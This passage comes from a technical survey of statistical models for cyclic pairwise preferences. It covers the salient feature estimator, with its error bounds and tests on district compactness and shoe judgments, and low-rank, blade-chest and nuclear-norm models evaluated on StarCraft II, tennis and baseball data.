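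When there are many more pairs than features, a wrong selection function will usually fit worse, so researchers can compare several candidates. Bower and Balzano choose the value of t that does best on separate data. In their simulations, the estimates were very sensitive to t. They leave learning the selection function to future work.

Top-t is also simpler than the behaviour it is meant to represent. Bower and Balzano argue that people use a few features when those stand out, but consider all features when none do. In their example of three legislative districts, one has a much more or less irregular outline than the other two, so people can compare it with either one on that feature alone. The other two look alike, so people have to weigh all their features. But top-t always selects t features, regardless of how large the differences are. A different selection function could follow the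 theory more closely by choosing every feature whose difference exceeds a threshold, or all features if none does, and the estimator would work in the same way.

The model also simplifies by leaving some features out entirely. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) instead lets each feature's weight vary with the available options, so fast service could matter more among cheap restaurants and the wine list more among expensive ones.

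The model also uses one selection function and one set of weights for everybody, and treats any remaining disagreement as noise. Tversky thought people differ in both. One employer may judge applicants by intelligence and experience, and another by competence and sociability. The difference between IQs of 123 and 127 may matter to some people and not to others.

### Top-t depends on the units

Changing the units does not affect an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with features. If durability is measured in months instead of years, its weight falls from 3 to 0.25 and every score stays the same. But top-t compares the raw sizes of the differences, and a difference of 1 year becomes 12 months. Durability then has the largest difference in all three pairs of shoes. The model predicts that B beats A 95% of the time, B beats C 99.8% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. The cycle disappears, although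 only the units have changed.

Bower and Balzano deal with this by standardising each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data. This removes the effect of the units but makes the selected features depend on which other items are in the data. With only A, B and C, all three features have the same standard deviation, so standardising leaves the cycle in place. Adding D, with its style score of 4, greatly increases the standard deviation of style. The difference in style between A and C falls to 1.35 standard deviations, below the 1.41 for durability. The model now predicts that people choose between A and C by durability and prefer A 95% of the time, even though shoppers who have never seen D have no reason to change how they compare A and C.

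The measure that Bordalo and colleagues use does not depend on the units, because it divides the difference by the size of the values. But it requires a meaningful zero, since adding $40 to both prices changes the result. Such a shift doesn't affect top-t. The two wines differ by $10 in price and $10 in quality both in the shop and in the restaurant, so top-t can't explain why the buyer's choice changes. Which measure is better depends on whether people notice absolute or proportional differences, and that may vary by feature.

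### Would people use every feature in a full ranking?

Bower and Balzano assume that anyone able to rank all the items at once would use every feature. This is hard to check for a long list, since they also say that collecting full rankings of many items is not feasible. The assumption also does not follow from the rest of their model, which they extend to choices among more than two items by letting the selection function depend on the whole set. If people ranked all four shoes with the top-1 rule, they would use only style, which varies the most in the original units, and their most likely order would be D, C, B, A. The full-feature ranking is B, A, D, C. To produce it, people would have to use every feature once they saw the whole set, and nothing in the top-t rule makes them do so.

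Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021) provide some evidence for the assumption in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*. They first asked people which of two districts was more compact, but the answers were too unreliable to use. They suspected that people judged one pair by roundness and the next by length and width. They then asked new participants to rank 100 districts, including 20 pairs from the earlier experiment. On average, two people's rankings agreed on which district was more compact in 75% of these pairs. When participants ranked the districts again two weeks later, their new rankings agreed with their old ones on 88% of the pairs. Both figures were higher than those for the direct comparisons.

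This is good evidence that people apply a more stable standard when they rank many items together, but not that the standard includes every feature. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that ranking encourages people to settle on a single dimension of compactness, and someone who ranked all 100 districts by roundness alone would be perfectly consistent. People may also have paid more attention when ranking, which Kaufman and colleagues note is less tedious than answering a long series of similar questions. Compactness is also a legal requirement that presumes a shared standard, whereas people choosing shoes need not agree on one.

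If people would use every feature in a full ranking, Tversky's example of a car buyer suggests that this ranking can be a better guide to what they want than their pairwise choices. The buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and other accessories one at a time, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the buyer then decides that the accessories together are not worth the extra $504. Ignoring small price differences led the buyer to a choice that they rejected after seeing the total.

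Tversky's participants also thought that preferences should be transitive. When he showed one student the cycles in the student's own choices, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that produces such cycles, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky doubted that following the rule was irrational, because weighing every feature takes effort and a shortcut may usually come close to what he called a person's "true preference". He designed his experiments to find cases where it does not.

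A small gap in IQ may be only measurement error, which gives the employer a better reason to ignore it than saving effort. A full-feature ranking would give a three-point gap half the weight of a six-point gap, even if the employer is right to ignore the smaller one. In that case, the employer may stand by each choice in the cycle, and the full-feature ranking would misrepresent those preferences.

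## How well the salient feature estimator recovers the ranking

If people hold a full-feature ranking, the salient feature estimator can recover it only when the comparisons determine the weight of every feature. Bower and Balzano prove when this is possible and how many comparisons are enough. In their tests, the estimator worked well on simulated choices when the selection function was right. On judgments of legislative districts, it usually beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with features, but it had no advantage on pictures of shoes.

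### When the comparisons determine the weights

The comparisons can determine the weights if and only if the masked differences, which are zero for the features that people ignore, span the feature space. They span it when every list of d numbers is a weighted sum of them. Otherwise, some change to the weights leaves the log-odds of every pair the same, so no amount of data can detect it.

In the running example, the masked differences are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and, for C against A, (0, 0, 2), which span all three dimensions. But if durability is measured in months, the top-1 rule selects durability for every pair, so the comparisons give no information about comfort or style. A large enough weight on style would then put C first without changing any prediction.

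With masking, changing the weights can reorder the items even when every prediction stays the same, because the ranking uses features left out of the comparisons. In the ordinary fit with features, weight changes that leave every prediction the same also leave the ranking the same.

### The error bound

Suppose we draw m pairs at random, with replacement, and ask for one comparison of each. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the estimated ones, and measure the error by the square root of the sum of squared differences between them. Bower and Balzano prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

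error ≤ (4/λ) (2 + e^b + e^−b) √[ (3β²d + 4β√d) log(4d/δ) / (6m) ].

The quantities in the bound are:

- d, the number of features;
- b, the largest log-odds of any pair, ignoring sign;
- β, the largest difference between two items on any selected feature;
- λ, a measure of how much the comparisons reveal about the hardest combination of weights to estimate.

For each direction in feature space, we can square every pair's masked difference along that direction and average over all pairs. λ is the smallest of these averages. It is positive exactly when the masked differences span the space. In the running example, each feature has a masked difference of 2 in one of the three pairs, so λ is 4/3.

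The factor containing b is large when some results are nearly certain. It is 5 when b is 1 and 405 when b is 6, as in the running example. Near-certain results make weights hard to estimate because win rates of 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart in a small sample but imply very different log-odds.

The bound applies when the search is limited to weights that keep every pair's log-odds within b and there are enough comparisons. The minimum number of comparisons is larger when λ is small or when the masked differences vary greatly from pair to pair. The number of items does not appear in the bound, but adding items can change λ, b and β.

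### How many comparisons are enough

If λ, b, β and the variation between pairs stay about the same as features are added, on the order of d log d comparisons keep the error below a fixed level. With m comparisons, each weight has a squared error of roughly 1/m, so the total over d weights is roughly d/m. The logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one estimate is unusually bad.

If people use one feature per pair and use each feature equally often, the number of comparisons needed rises to about d² log d. Only m/d of the m comparisons depend on any given feature, so each weight has a squared error of about d/m, and the total is about d²/m. With 10 features, this takes about ten times as many comparisons as the first case.

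More comparisons are needed if people rarely use one of the features. When each comparison involves only one feature, the error bound is inversely proportional to the share of pairs that use the rarest feature. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes ten times larger, and bringing it back down takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The hundredfold increase is pessimistic, because the regression in this case splits into a separate problem for each weight, so a feature with a tenth of the share needs only about ten times as many comparisons.

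### From weights to a ranking

Small errors in the weights matter only if they change the order of two items. Let M be the length of the longest feature vector. If the error in the weights is at most α/(2M), every score is within α/2 of its true value, so two items whose true scores differ by more than α stay in the right order.

If α is the k-th smallest score gap among all pairs, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/α² guarantees that at most k − 1 pairs come out in the wrong order. The gaps among the three shoes are 0.5, 3.5 and 4. The second gap is seven times the first, so guaranteeing the whole order takes 49 times as many comparisons as guaranteeing the order of all but one pair.

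These guarantees are far too cautious for planning a study. For the three shoes, the formula requires about 5.4 billion comparisons to guarantee the order B, A, C with 95% probability. In practice, if we add half a win to each side as before, about 1,000 comparisons of each pair give that order roughly 95% of the time. That is still a lot for three items. Most of the uncertainty comes from durability, whose weight depends on how rarely C beats B.

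### Simulated choices

Bower and Balzano simulated 100 items with 10 features each, drawing the features and weights at random. When each comparison used only a few features, some preferences violated even weak stochastic transitivity. Violations became rarer as t, the number of features used per pair, increased. At t = 10, every comparison used all the features, so there were no violations and no pairs in which the lower-ranked item usually won.

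In a simulation, choices followed the top-1 rule, and the number of comparisons doubled repeatedly from 100 to 51,200. The error of the salient feature fit kept falling as the data grew, but the error of the ordinary fit with features did not improve. More data only brings the ordinary fit closer to its best approximation of the choices, which here has the wrong weights. The salient feature fit also did well at ranking 100 items that were not in the training data.

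In theory, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons, so a plot of error against m has a slope of −0.5 when both axes use logarithms of the same base. Bower and Balzano report slopes of −0.151 for the bound and −0.154 for the observed errors, leaving out the two smallest samples. These match the predicted rate if the plot uses base-10 logarithms for the error and base-2 logarithms for m, since −0.5 × log₁₀ 2 = −0.1505. If so, the observed error shrank as m to the power −0.51, and each doubling of the data cut it by about 30%. If both axes used the same base, a slope of −0.154 would mean each doubling cut the error by only 10%.

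These results depend on using the right value of t. When the true value was 1, t = 2 was second best once there were more than about 1,000 comparisons. When the true value was 3, t = 2 and t = 4 gave roughly equal errors, and t = 1 did worst, even compared with t = 10, which is the ordinary fit with features. Assuming that people use fewer features than they do can therefore be worse than assuming that they use all of them.

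### Judgments of legislative districts

The district data come from Kaufman and colleagues' work on how people judge compactness. Existing measures of compactness often disagree. One measure is the share of the smallest enclosing circle that the district fills, and another is the share of its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around it. These two measures rank four Alabama districts in opposite orders, so someone who switched between them could easily make inconsistent choices.

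In an experiment with 40 online workers and 20 pairs of districts, two people's direct comparisons agreed 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The same person gave the same answer two weeks later 65% of the time. Comparisons this noisy can still be informative in large numbers. If 64% of people prefer the same one of the two districts in each pair, two people chosen at random agree 54% of the time, but enough answers would show which district the majority prefers.

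Bower and Balzano used two other sets of comparisons from the same project. After dropping pairs with fewer than five answers, they had 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, an average of 55 per pair. The pairs involved 122 districts, too many for 94 pairs to connect, so a model with a separate score for each district could not rank them all. A model based on features can, and the data included 27 features of each district's shape.

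In 48 groups of three districts, people had compared all three pairs and there was a clear order to test. Of these groups, 17 violated the strong form of stochastic transitivity and three violated the moderate form. None violated the weak form, so they contain no observed three-item cycle. Bower and Balzano counted violations in the observed win rates without testing whether there were more than chance would produce, so noise may explain some of the 17.

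Bower and Balzano's data give some direct evidence that people's comparisons departed from their rankings. They had both direct comparisons and full rankings for 20 pairs of districts. In four pairs, the district that usually won the comparison usually ranked lower. They do not report how close these four results were, so chance may have reversed some of them.

### Predicting the district rankings

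Bower and Balzano fitted several models to the direct comparisons and compared the resulting rankings with those people made by ordering many districts at once. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They chose t and the other settings using one set of rankings, made by 13 people, and tested the models on seven other sets.

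| Rankings used for testing | Salient feature model | Bradley–Terry with features | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 people, including judges and students | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 103 online workers | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Undergraduates, set 1 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Undergraduates, set 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Undergraduates, set 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Undergraduates, set 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
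| Undergraduates, set 5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The salient feature model beat the ordinary fit with features on six of the seven sets. It also beat RankNet, a neural network that computes one score for each item from its features, on the same six. Its average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary fit and 0.28 for RankNet. It agreed with an individual's ranking on about 67% of pairs, compared with about 60% for the ordinary fit.

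Six wins out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the seven tests were independent, a method no better than its rival would win at least six about 6% of the time. They are not independent, because the same few undergraduates produced five of the sets and the first two sets use the same districts. Bower and Balzano also had to drop half of the 20 districts in each of those two sets because data on features were missing.

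RankNet gives each district the same score whatever its opponent, yet it closed about half the gap between the ordinary fit and the salient feature model. Some of the salient feature model's gain may therefore come from replacing a poor linear model rather than from representing how people switch features. RankNet might also have done better with other settings. One version scored 0.48 on the rankings used for choosing settings, compared with 0.41 for the version in the table, but Bower and Balzano rejected the higher-scoring version because retraining it on the same data sometimes gave completely different results.

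The training comparisons further support the salient feature model, which predicted the majority choice in 69% of the training pairs, compared with 56% for the ordinary fit, although both have 27 weights. But the two fits penalised large weights to different degrees. The best ordinary fit penalised them so strongly that all its weights were close to zero, which limited how closely it could match the training data.

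The best value of t was 2, so the chosen model assumes that people compare districts on only two of the 27 features at a time. For the training pairs, the top-2 rule never selected the area of the smallest enclosing circle or the variation in the horizontal coordinates of the district's outline. The comparisons therefore could not determine the weights of these two features, and the penalty set them to zero. Both had very small weights in the ordinary fit too, so leaving them out probably made little difference.

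### Learning from full rankings instead

All of these correlations are low compared with what the features make possible. Kaufman and colleagues used similar features to train a combination of four prediction methods directly on full rankings. Its predictions for new sets of 100 districts had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with a summary of people's rankings, or very roughly 0.75 to 0.83 on Kendall's scale. Part of the difference arises because a summary of many rankings is easier to predict than one person's ranking. But the result shows that the features were not what limited the models trained on comparisons.

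Full rankings are also more practical than researchers often assume. In *Supplementary Appendix*, Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2020) report that students and online workers took about 45 to 90 minutes to rank 100 districts, which form 4,950 pairs. For lists of this length, ranking all the items may be a better use of people's time than making pairwise comparisons whose distortions must then be corrected.

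The instructions may have made the rankings more alike. Some participants read that they would do better the more their rankings resembled other people's, which encourages people to guess the common view instead of giving their own. Kaufman and colleagues found that such passages made no difference among people already familiar with compactness, but they had added the passages mainly for people who were not.

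### Comparisons of shoes

The second dataset, UT Zappos50K, contains pictures of shoes and people's judgments of which of two shoes is more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Some questions are easy, such as whether a slipper or a high heel is more comfortable, while others compare two similar shoes. Each attribute has about 2,700 to 2,900 pairs involving more than 5,000 shoes, and five people judged each pair. The features are nearly a thousand measurements of colour and shape that software extracted from the pictures.

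Bower and Balzano trained a separate model for each attribute and measured how often it predicted the majority choice in new pairs. On the easy questions, the salient feature model averaged 76.5% and the ordinary fit with features averaged 77%. On the hard ones, they averaged 58.5% and 59%. The salient feature model did better in one of the eight comparisons, tied in three and did worse in four, and every difference was small compared with the variation between random splits of the data.

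The best value of t varied widely between splits. For comfort, it ranged from 40 to 950, which suggests that changing it made little difference to the predictions. Bower and Balzano consider the model reasonable for these data because it matched the accuracy of the ordinary fit while using fewer features per comparison. But equal accuracy is not evidence that people ignore the other features.

The shoe questions also give people less reason to switch between standards, which is the behaviour the model describes, because each question names the attribute to judge. The features are measurements of images, and people may not notice a large difference in one of them. The districts suit the model better, because compactness has several visible aspects and the question does not specify which one matters.

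Neither dataset can test whether the estimator recovers a ranking from cyclic choices. The shoe data have no full rankings, and no three shoes were compared in all three pairs, so three-item cycles can't be detected. The district data have full rankings but no observed three-item cycles. Evidence that the estimator can do so comes from simulations in which the ranking exists by construction. The district results support the more limited claim that accounting for which features stand out can bring an estimated order closer to the one people give when they rank many items together.

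## Estimating the cycles without item features: low-rank models

Without item features, researchers can still model cycles by estimating the log-odds matrix directly. Low-rank models describe each item by a few numbers instead of one score, and compute the log-odds of every pair from them. They treat cycles as part of how the items compare rather than as distortions of a hidden ranking. One such estimator predicted the winner in 76.6% of matches in the video game StarCraft II, versus 71.3% for the Bradley–Terry model, but did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry on professional tennis.

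The matrix needs some simple structure because most pairs have few comparisons or none. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that a model with a separate probability for every pair can only repeat the observed share of wins, and makes no prediction for two items that have never been compared.

### Why the rank is even

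The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Swapping i and j flips the sign of an entry in a log-odds matrix, so the matrix is skew-symmetric and its rank is always even.

The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even. Transposing a square matrix leaves its determinant unchanged. If the matrix is skew-symmetric, transposing it also flips the sign of every entry, which multiplies the determinant by −1 when the number of rows is odd. The determinant of an odd-sized skew-symmetric matrix therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero, and the matrix cannot have full rank. Any skew-symmetric matrix of rank r contains a full-rank submatrix formed from r of its rows and the same r columns. This submatrix is also skew-symmetric, so r must be even.

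A matrix of rank 2k is a sum of k matrices of rank two. Each of these places every item at a point in a plane, as in the description of CloseSort, and the log-odds add up over the planes:

L(i, j) = Σ [x_m(i) y_m(j) − y_m(i) x_m(j)], with the sum over the planes m = 1 to k.

For 100 items, a rank-two matrix has 197 free numbers, about twice as many as the Bradley–Terry model.

### What rank two can represent

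The Bradley–Terry matrix has rank two unless all the scores are equal. Row i is s(i) times a row of ones, minus the row of scores, so every row is a combination of these two.

Rock-paper-scissors also needs only rank two. If we place the three moves at equal angles around the origin, each at a distance of 3, every winning move has log-odds of 7.8 and wins 99.96% of the time.

Bradley–Terry rules out cycles because its points lie on a line, not because its rank is low. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) proves that a rank-two model reduces to score differences exactly when the points are collinear. This is because the triangle sum of three items is, up to sign, twice the area of the triangle formed by their points. In the running example, the points (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (1, −2) form a triangle of area 5, and the triangle sum is 10. Three items form a cycle only if their triangle also contains the origin.

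Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, show that a rank-two matrix cannot represent a cycle of three items that all lose to a fourth, or all beat it. An item beats the items within half a turn of it in one direction and loses to those within half a turn in the other. The three points of a cycle surround the origin, so they cannot all lie on the same side of a fourth item. The paper also proves that if there are no ties and no four items form such a group, some rank-two matrix gives the same majority choices.

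Suppose a new item D beats both A and B with log-odds of 1, and nobody has compared it with C. Under rank two, the log-odds of D against C must be −2.33, so C should win 91% of the time. This prediction is useful if the items have a rank-two structure, but badly wrong if D is better than all three. Rank four can fit any table of four items, but Rajkumar and colleagues prove that some patterns among n items need a rank at least on the order of √n.

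### The blade-chest model

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016 to predict the results of games. Each player i has an ordinary score r(i) and two vectors with d entries each, a blade b(i) and a chest c(i). In one version, as Spearing and colleagues write it, the log-odds are

L(i, j) = |b(j) − c(i)|² − |b(i) − c(j)|² + r(i) − r(j),

where the bars stand for length. Player i has an advantage when its blade is close to j's chest and j's blade is far from i's chest. For rock-paper-scissors, we can put the three chests at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each blade at the chest of the player it beats. If the sides have length 3, each winner has log-odds of 9.

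The other version uses products instead of distances:

L(i, j) = b(i)·c(j) − b(j)·c(i) + r(i) − r(j),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Multiplying out the squared distances in the first version gives twice the product terms plus a difference of two scores, which depend on the lengths of each player's vectors. Since r(i) can absorb those scores, the two versions can produce exactly the same matrices. The blades and chests contribute a rank of up to 2d, and the scores up to two more.

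According to Makhijani and Ugander, the model improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry when d is small. It performs well when d grows in proportion to the number of players, but then the number of parameters grows as fast as the number of pairs.

### Majority voting among attributes

Makhijani and Ugander propose a model with three attributes per item and no overall score. Item i beats j on attribute l with a probability q_l that depends on the difference between their values, as in the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model. The three results are independent, and the item that wins at least two of them wins the comparison:

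p(i, j) = q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃.

The log-odds matrix need not have low rank in this model, but three numbers per item still determine every entry.

Suppose three items have attributes (1, 3, −1), (−1, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 1). In cyclic order, each item leads the next by 2 points on two attributes and trails by 4 on the third. With logistic probabilities, each wins 78% of its comparisons with the next. Tripling every attribute raises this to 99.5%. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the win probabilities in a cycle of any length can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

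The three attributes rank the items in the same three orders as the voters in Condorcet's paradox. Someone who picked one attribute at random for each comparison could not make the cyclic choice more than two thirds of the time on every link of the cycle. Someone who considers all three attributes and follows the majority can make it almost every time. This person ignores no attribute, unlike the shoppers in the salient feature model. Each item's attributes add up to 3, so even a ranking that weighted all the features equally would be a three-way tie.

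Another way to produce cycles is to keep one random score per item but let its distribution differ between items. The statistician Bradley Efron devised four dice in which each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability 2/3. If three items have independent random scores, the smallest win probability in a cycle can be at most 0.618. The smallest in the running example is 0.731, so no three dice could produce that cycle.

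### Why these models have false peaks

The Bradley–Terry model has no false peaks because its log-likelihood is concave. Makhijani and Ugander consider any model that gives each item a vector of parameters and computes p(i, j) from the two vectors by a fixed formula, f. They prove that if f can produce a cycle, log f is not concave. A search may then stop at a false peak.

They assume that f stays the same when both vectors shift or change scale together, but a shorter argument needs neither assumption. Suppose that log f is concave and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. In the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), the first vectors average to m, the mean of all three vectors, and so do the second. By concavity, log f(m, m) is at least the average of log f over the three pairs, so f(m, m) is above one half. But two items with identical parameters must each win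 exactly half the time, which is a contradiction.

False peaks may still be rare in practice. Makhijani and Ugander fitted each model five times to each of nine datasets and reached almost the same likelihood every time. Seven of the datasets came from elections, one from ratings of jokes and one from the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*. The blade-chest and majority-vote models predicted about equally well on every dataset except the jokes, where the majority-vote model's error was 32% lower.

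These tests compare models that all allow cycles, so they do not show how much allowing cycles helps. Most of the datasets also contained few cycles. The observed majorities formed a cycle in 476 of the 6,545 groups of three game characters, or 7%, but in only 90 of the 161,700 groups of three jokes. The election and joke comparisons came from rankings and ratings, so their cycles can arise only from pooling different people's answers or from missing answers, not from one person's cyclic preferences.

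### Sorting pairs into clusters

Spearing and colleagues keep one skill score per item and add a separate term for each pair:

L(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + θ(i, j), where θ(j, i) = −θ(i, j).

This model can fit any table, but it has more unknowns than pairs. Fixing the skill of one item at zero, along with every θ that involves that item, makes the values identifiable. In the running example, fixing A this way gives B a skill of −3, C a skill of 1, and the pair B and C a θ of 10, which is the whole triangle sum.

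With many items, estimating every θ separately would mostly fit noise. Spearing and colleagues assume that θ takes only a few distinct sizes instead of limiting the rank. They sort the pairs into clusters that share a size, with a cluster at zero for the pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and sort the items into skill levels in the same way. The numbers of sizes and skill levels are unknown, so the fitting procedure samples from a Bayesian posterior distribution by splitting, merging, adding and deleting clusters.

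They tested the model on nine seasons of American League baseball, from 2010 to 2018, with 14 or 15 teams per season. For each season, they fitted the models to a random 70% of the games and predicted the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. They measured the average reduction in log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result) compared with giving each team a 50% chance in every game.

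| Model | Average reduction over nine seasons | 2013 season | 2018 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered model | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.073 |
| Majority vote | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.046 |

The clustered model did best in every season, and its total improvement over coin tossing was 2.8 times that of Bradley–Terry. But even the best model's log-loss was only about 7% below the 0.693 of a coin toss. The random splits also put games from the same weeks in both the training and test data. The result is good evidence that some match-ups departed from what the teams' overall skills would predict during a season, but not that the same match-ups would do so the next year. Spearing and colleagues left out home advantage, though in most pairs each team hosted nearly half the games.

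For 2018, the data strongly favoured a single non-zero size of θ. Baltimore, for example, won 11 of its 19 games against Tampa Bay despite ranking lower. Bradley–Terry placed Tampa Bay sixth, partly because it played Baltimore so often. Spearing and colleagues also ranked the teams by the Borda scores estimated from the clustered model, which put Tampa Bay fifth.

The model assigns each pair of teams to a cluster separately, so the data cannot determine the cluster of a pair that never plays each other. This matters little in a league where every team plays every other, but it makes the method unsuitable for sparse data.

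### Estimating the matrix under a nuclear-norm limit

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid false peaks by estimating the entries of the log-odds matrix directly, instead of a vector for each item. They maximise

ℓ(L) = Σ [ y(i, j) log σ(L(i, j)) + y(j, i) log σ(L(j, i)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs. Without any restriction, this would only reproduce the observed win rates. They therefore require L to be skew-symmetric and its nuclear norm to be at most Cn, where n is the number of items and C is a constant.

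A matrix's singular values measure the sizes of the pieces that make it up. The nuclear norm is their sum, and the rank is how many of them are nonzero. In a skew-symmetric matrix, the nonzero singular values come in equal pairs, one pair for each plane. The matrix of the running example has singular values of 6.78, 6.78 and 0, so its nuclear norm is 13.56.

The average of two matrices within a nuclear-norm limit is also within it. Limiting the rank instead would not give a convex problem, because the average of two rank-two matrices can have rank four. Each term of ℓ is a concave function of one entry of L, so under the nuclear-norm limit every local maximum is a global maximum. Makhijani and Ugander's theorem does not apply, because the unknowns belong to pairs, not to individual items.

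A matrix of rank 2k whose log-odds are at most b in absolute value has a nuclear norm of at most √(2k) × bn, so the limit allows low-rank matrices if C is large enough. It also allows matrices with a few large singular values and many small ones, which suits results that depend on a few strong influences and many weak ones.

In outline, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with every entry at zero, so that every contest is even.
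2. Raise or lower the log-odds of each compared pair in proportion to the difference between observed wins and the wins that the current matrix predicts.
3. If the nuclear norm is above the limit, subtract the same amount from every singular value and set any that would become negative to zero. Use the smallest amount that meets the limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the matrix stops changing.

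Step 3, the projection, replaces the matrix with the closest one that meets the limit. Lee and Chen prove that the result is still skew-symmetric. In the running example, a limit of 6.78 would halve the log-odds to 1.5, 3 and 0.5, which weakens the cycle but keeps its direction, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit reverses C's win over A. In larger matrices, the projection tends to lower the rank by removing the smallest pieces. It also supplies estimates for pairs that have never met, because shrinking the singular values changes the whole matrix, including the entries that step 2 does not change.

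### The error rate

Let p be the lowest rate at which any pair is compared. Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the squared error in the estimated probabilities, averaged over all pairs, is at most a constant times

C / √(pn).

Up to a constant factor, pn is the number of opponents each item meets. If each item meets four times as many opponents, the bound on the squared error halves, but halving the typical error in a probability takes sixteen times as many. The result assumes that all pairs are compared at roughly similar rates and that each item meets at least on the order of log n opponents. With fewer, the comparisons would probably not connect all the items.

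No method can achieve a better rate for every matrix within the limit. Lee and Chen prove that for any method, some matrix within the limit has an error of at least a smaller constant times the same expression, with probability at least 3/8. The two bounds match except for their constants.

Both results concern the average error over pairs, so the estimate for a particular pair may be far off. Lee and Chen can bound the error for every pair at once only if the matrix has exactly low rank and the data are much denser, with each item meeting at least on the order of n^(2/3) log n opponents.

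In simulations with 500 to 2,000 items, the low-rank estimator had a lower error than Bradley–Terry in every setting, and only its error fell as the number of items grew. But the simulated matrices were generated at random, with ranks from 2 to 20 and no overall ranking built in, so Bradley–Terry was bound to do badly.

### StarCraft II and tennis

Lee and Chen then tested the estimator on two sets of real matches. They fitted the model to half the matches, used another 20% to choose C, refitted the model to these two groups combined, and tested it on the remaining 30%.

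| Data | Players | Pairs that had met | Chosen C | Lee and Chen's accuracy | Bradley–Terry accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 2010–2016 | 1,958 | 1.9% | 2.98 | 0.766 | 0.713 |
| Men's tennis, 2000–2018 | 723 | 6.4% | 0.43 | 0.652 | 0.658 |

The gain on StarCraft II is large given that a player had met only about 37 of the 1,957 possible opponents. Lee and Chen attribute it to the game's design, in which players choose among combat units that are strong against some units and weak against others. Part of the gain may also come from the nuclear-norm limit restraining the estimates for players with few matches, which can become extreme in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

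In the estimated StarCraft II matrix, about 70% of all groups of three players violate stochastic transitivity as Lee and Chen define it. Their definition amounts to the strong form, which requires a ranking in which every player has at least as good a chance against a lower-ranked opponent as against a higher-ranked one. The three legislative districts described earlier violate it even though their order is clear, so the 70% may include groups that do not form cycles.

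The 70% is also close to what random log-odds would produce. If the log-odds of every pair were independent draws from one symmetric distribution, a quarter of all groups of three would form cycles. In the rest, the strong form would hold only when the pair made up of the best and worst items had the largest log-odds, which happens a third of the time. Altogether, 75% of groups would violate the strong form. The estimated matrix is clearly more informative than random draws, since it predicts new matches well, but we can't tell from the 70% how many of the violations are cycles. The better accuracy on new matches is stronger evidence that one score per player is not enough.

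In tennis, the estimator was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than Bradley–Terry, and its log-likelihood on the test matches was about 3% worse. Lee and Chen suggest that professionals must be well-rounded, because opponents quickly exploit any weakness. If one score per player is nearly enough to predict results, the estimator's extra parameters mostly fit noise.

The limit also shrinks real differences in skill. The nuclear norm of a Bradley–Terry matrix is 2n times the standard deviation of the scores. With the value of C chosen for tennis, the scores could have a standard deviation of at most 0.215, so a player one standard deviation above average would beat an average player at most 55% of the time. A higher limit would allow larger differences in skill, but the model could also fit more noise. Some of the loss in tennis may therefore come from this shrinkage rather than from fitting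 cycles that do not exist.

### What a full matrix leaves open

A log-odds matrix gives predictions for pairs but no ranking. Lee and Chen propose choosing a group of items and scoring each item by its average probability of beating the members of that group. If the group is the whole set, the order is the same as the one given by the Borda scores. The order can change with the group. In the running example, A comes first when the group is all three items, but C comes first when it contains only A and C. CloseSort can find the most likely single order from a rank-two matrix.

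Accurate predictions also do not show whether a cycle is a distortion. In a game, the result is what matters, so a model that predicts it has captured the real relation between the players. But shoppers choosing between products may overlook features they care about. A rank-two matrix fits the three shoes in the running example exactly, and if shoppers were overlooking such features, it would still predict their choices correctly but misrepresent their own ranking.

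These models also cannot predict anything about a new item, because it has no results from which to estimate its row of the matrix. A model must instead compute that row from something known in advance, as low-rank models with item features do, and as preference embeddings do for the responses of language models.

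## Estimating the cycles from item features

A model that computes the log-odds from known features can allow cycles only if those log-odds can't always be written as a difference between two items' scores. It can do this by multiplying the two items' features together or by using a property of the pair. In a flock of canaries, one such property, whether two birds were mates, accounted for about a third of the cyclic part.

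### Multiplying the two items' features

Niranjan and Rajkumar (2017), in *Inductive Pairwise Ranking*, add products of features to the usual score difference. Their model is equivalent to

L(i, j) = s(i) − s(j) + Σ a(k, l) [x_k(i) x_l(j) − x_l(i) x_k(j)], with the sum over all pairs of features k and l,

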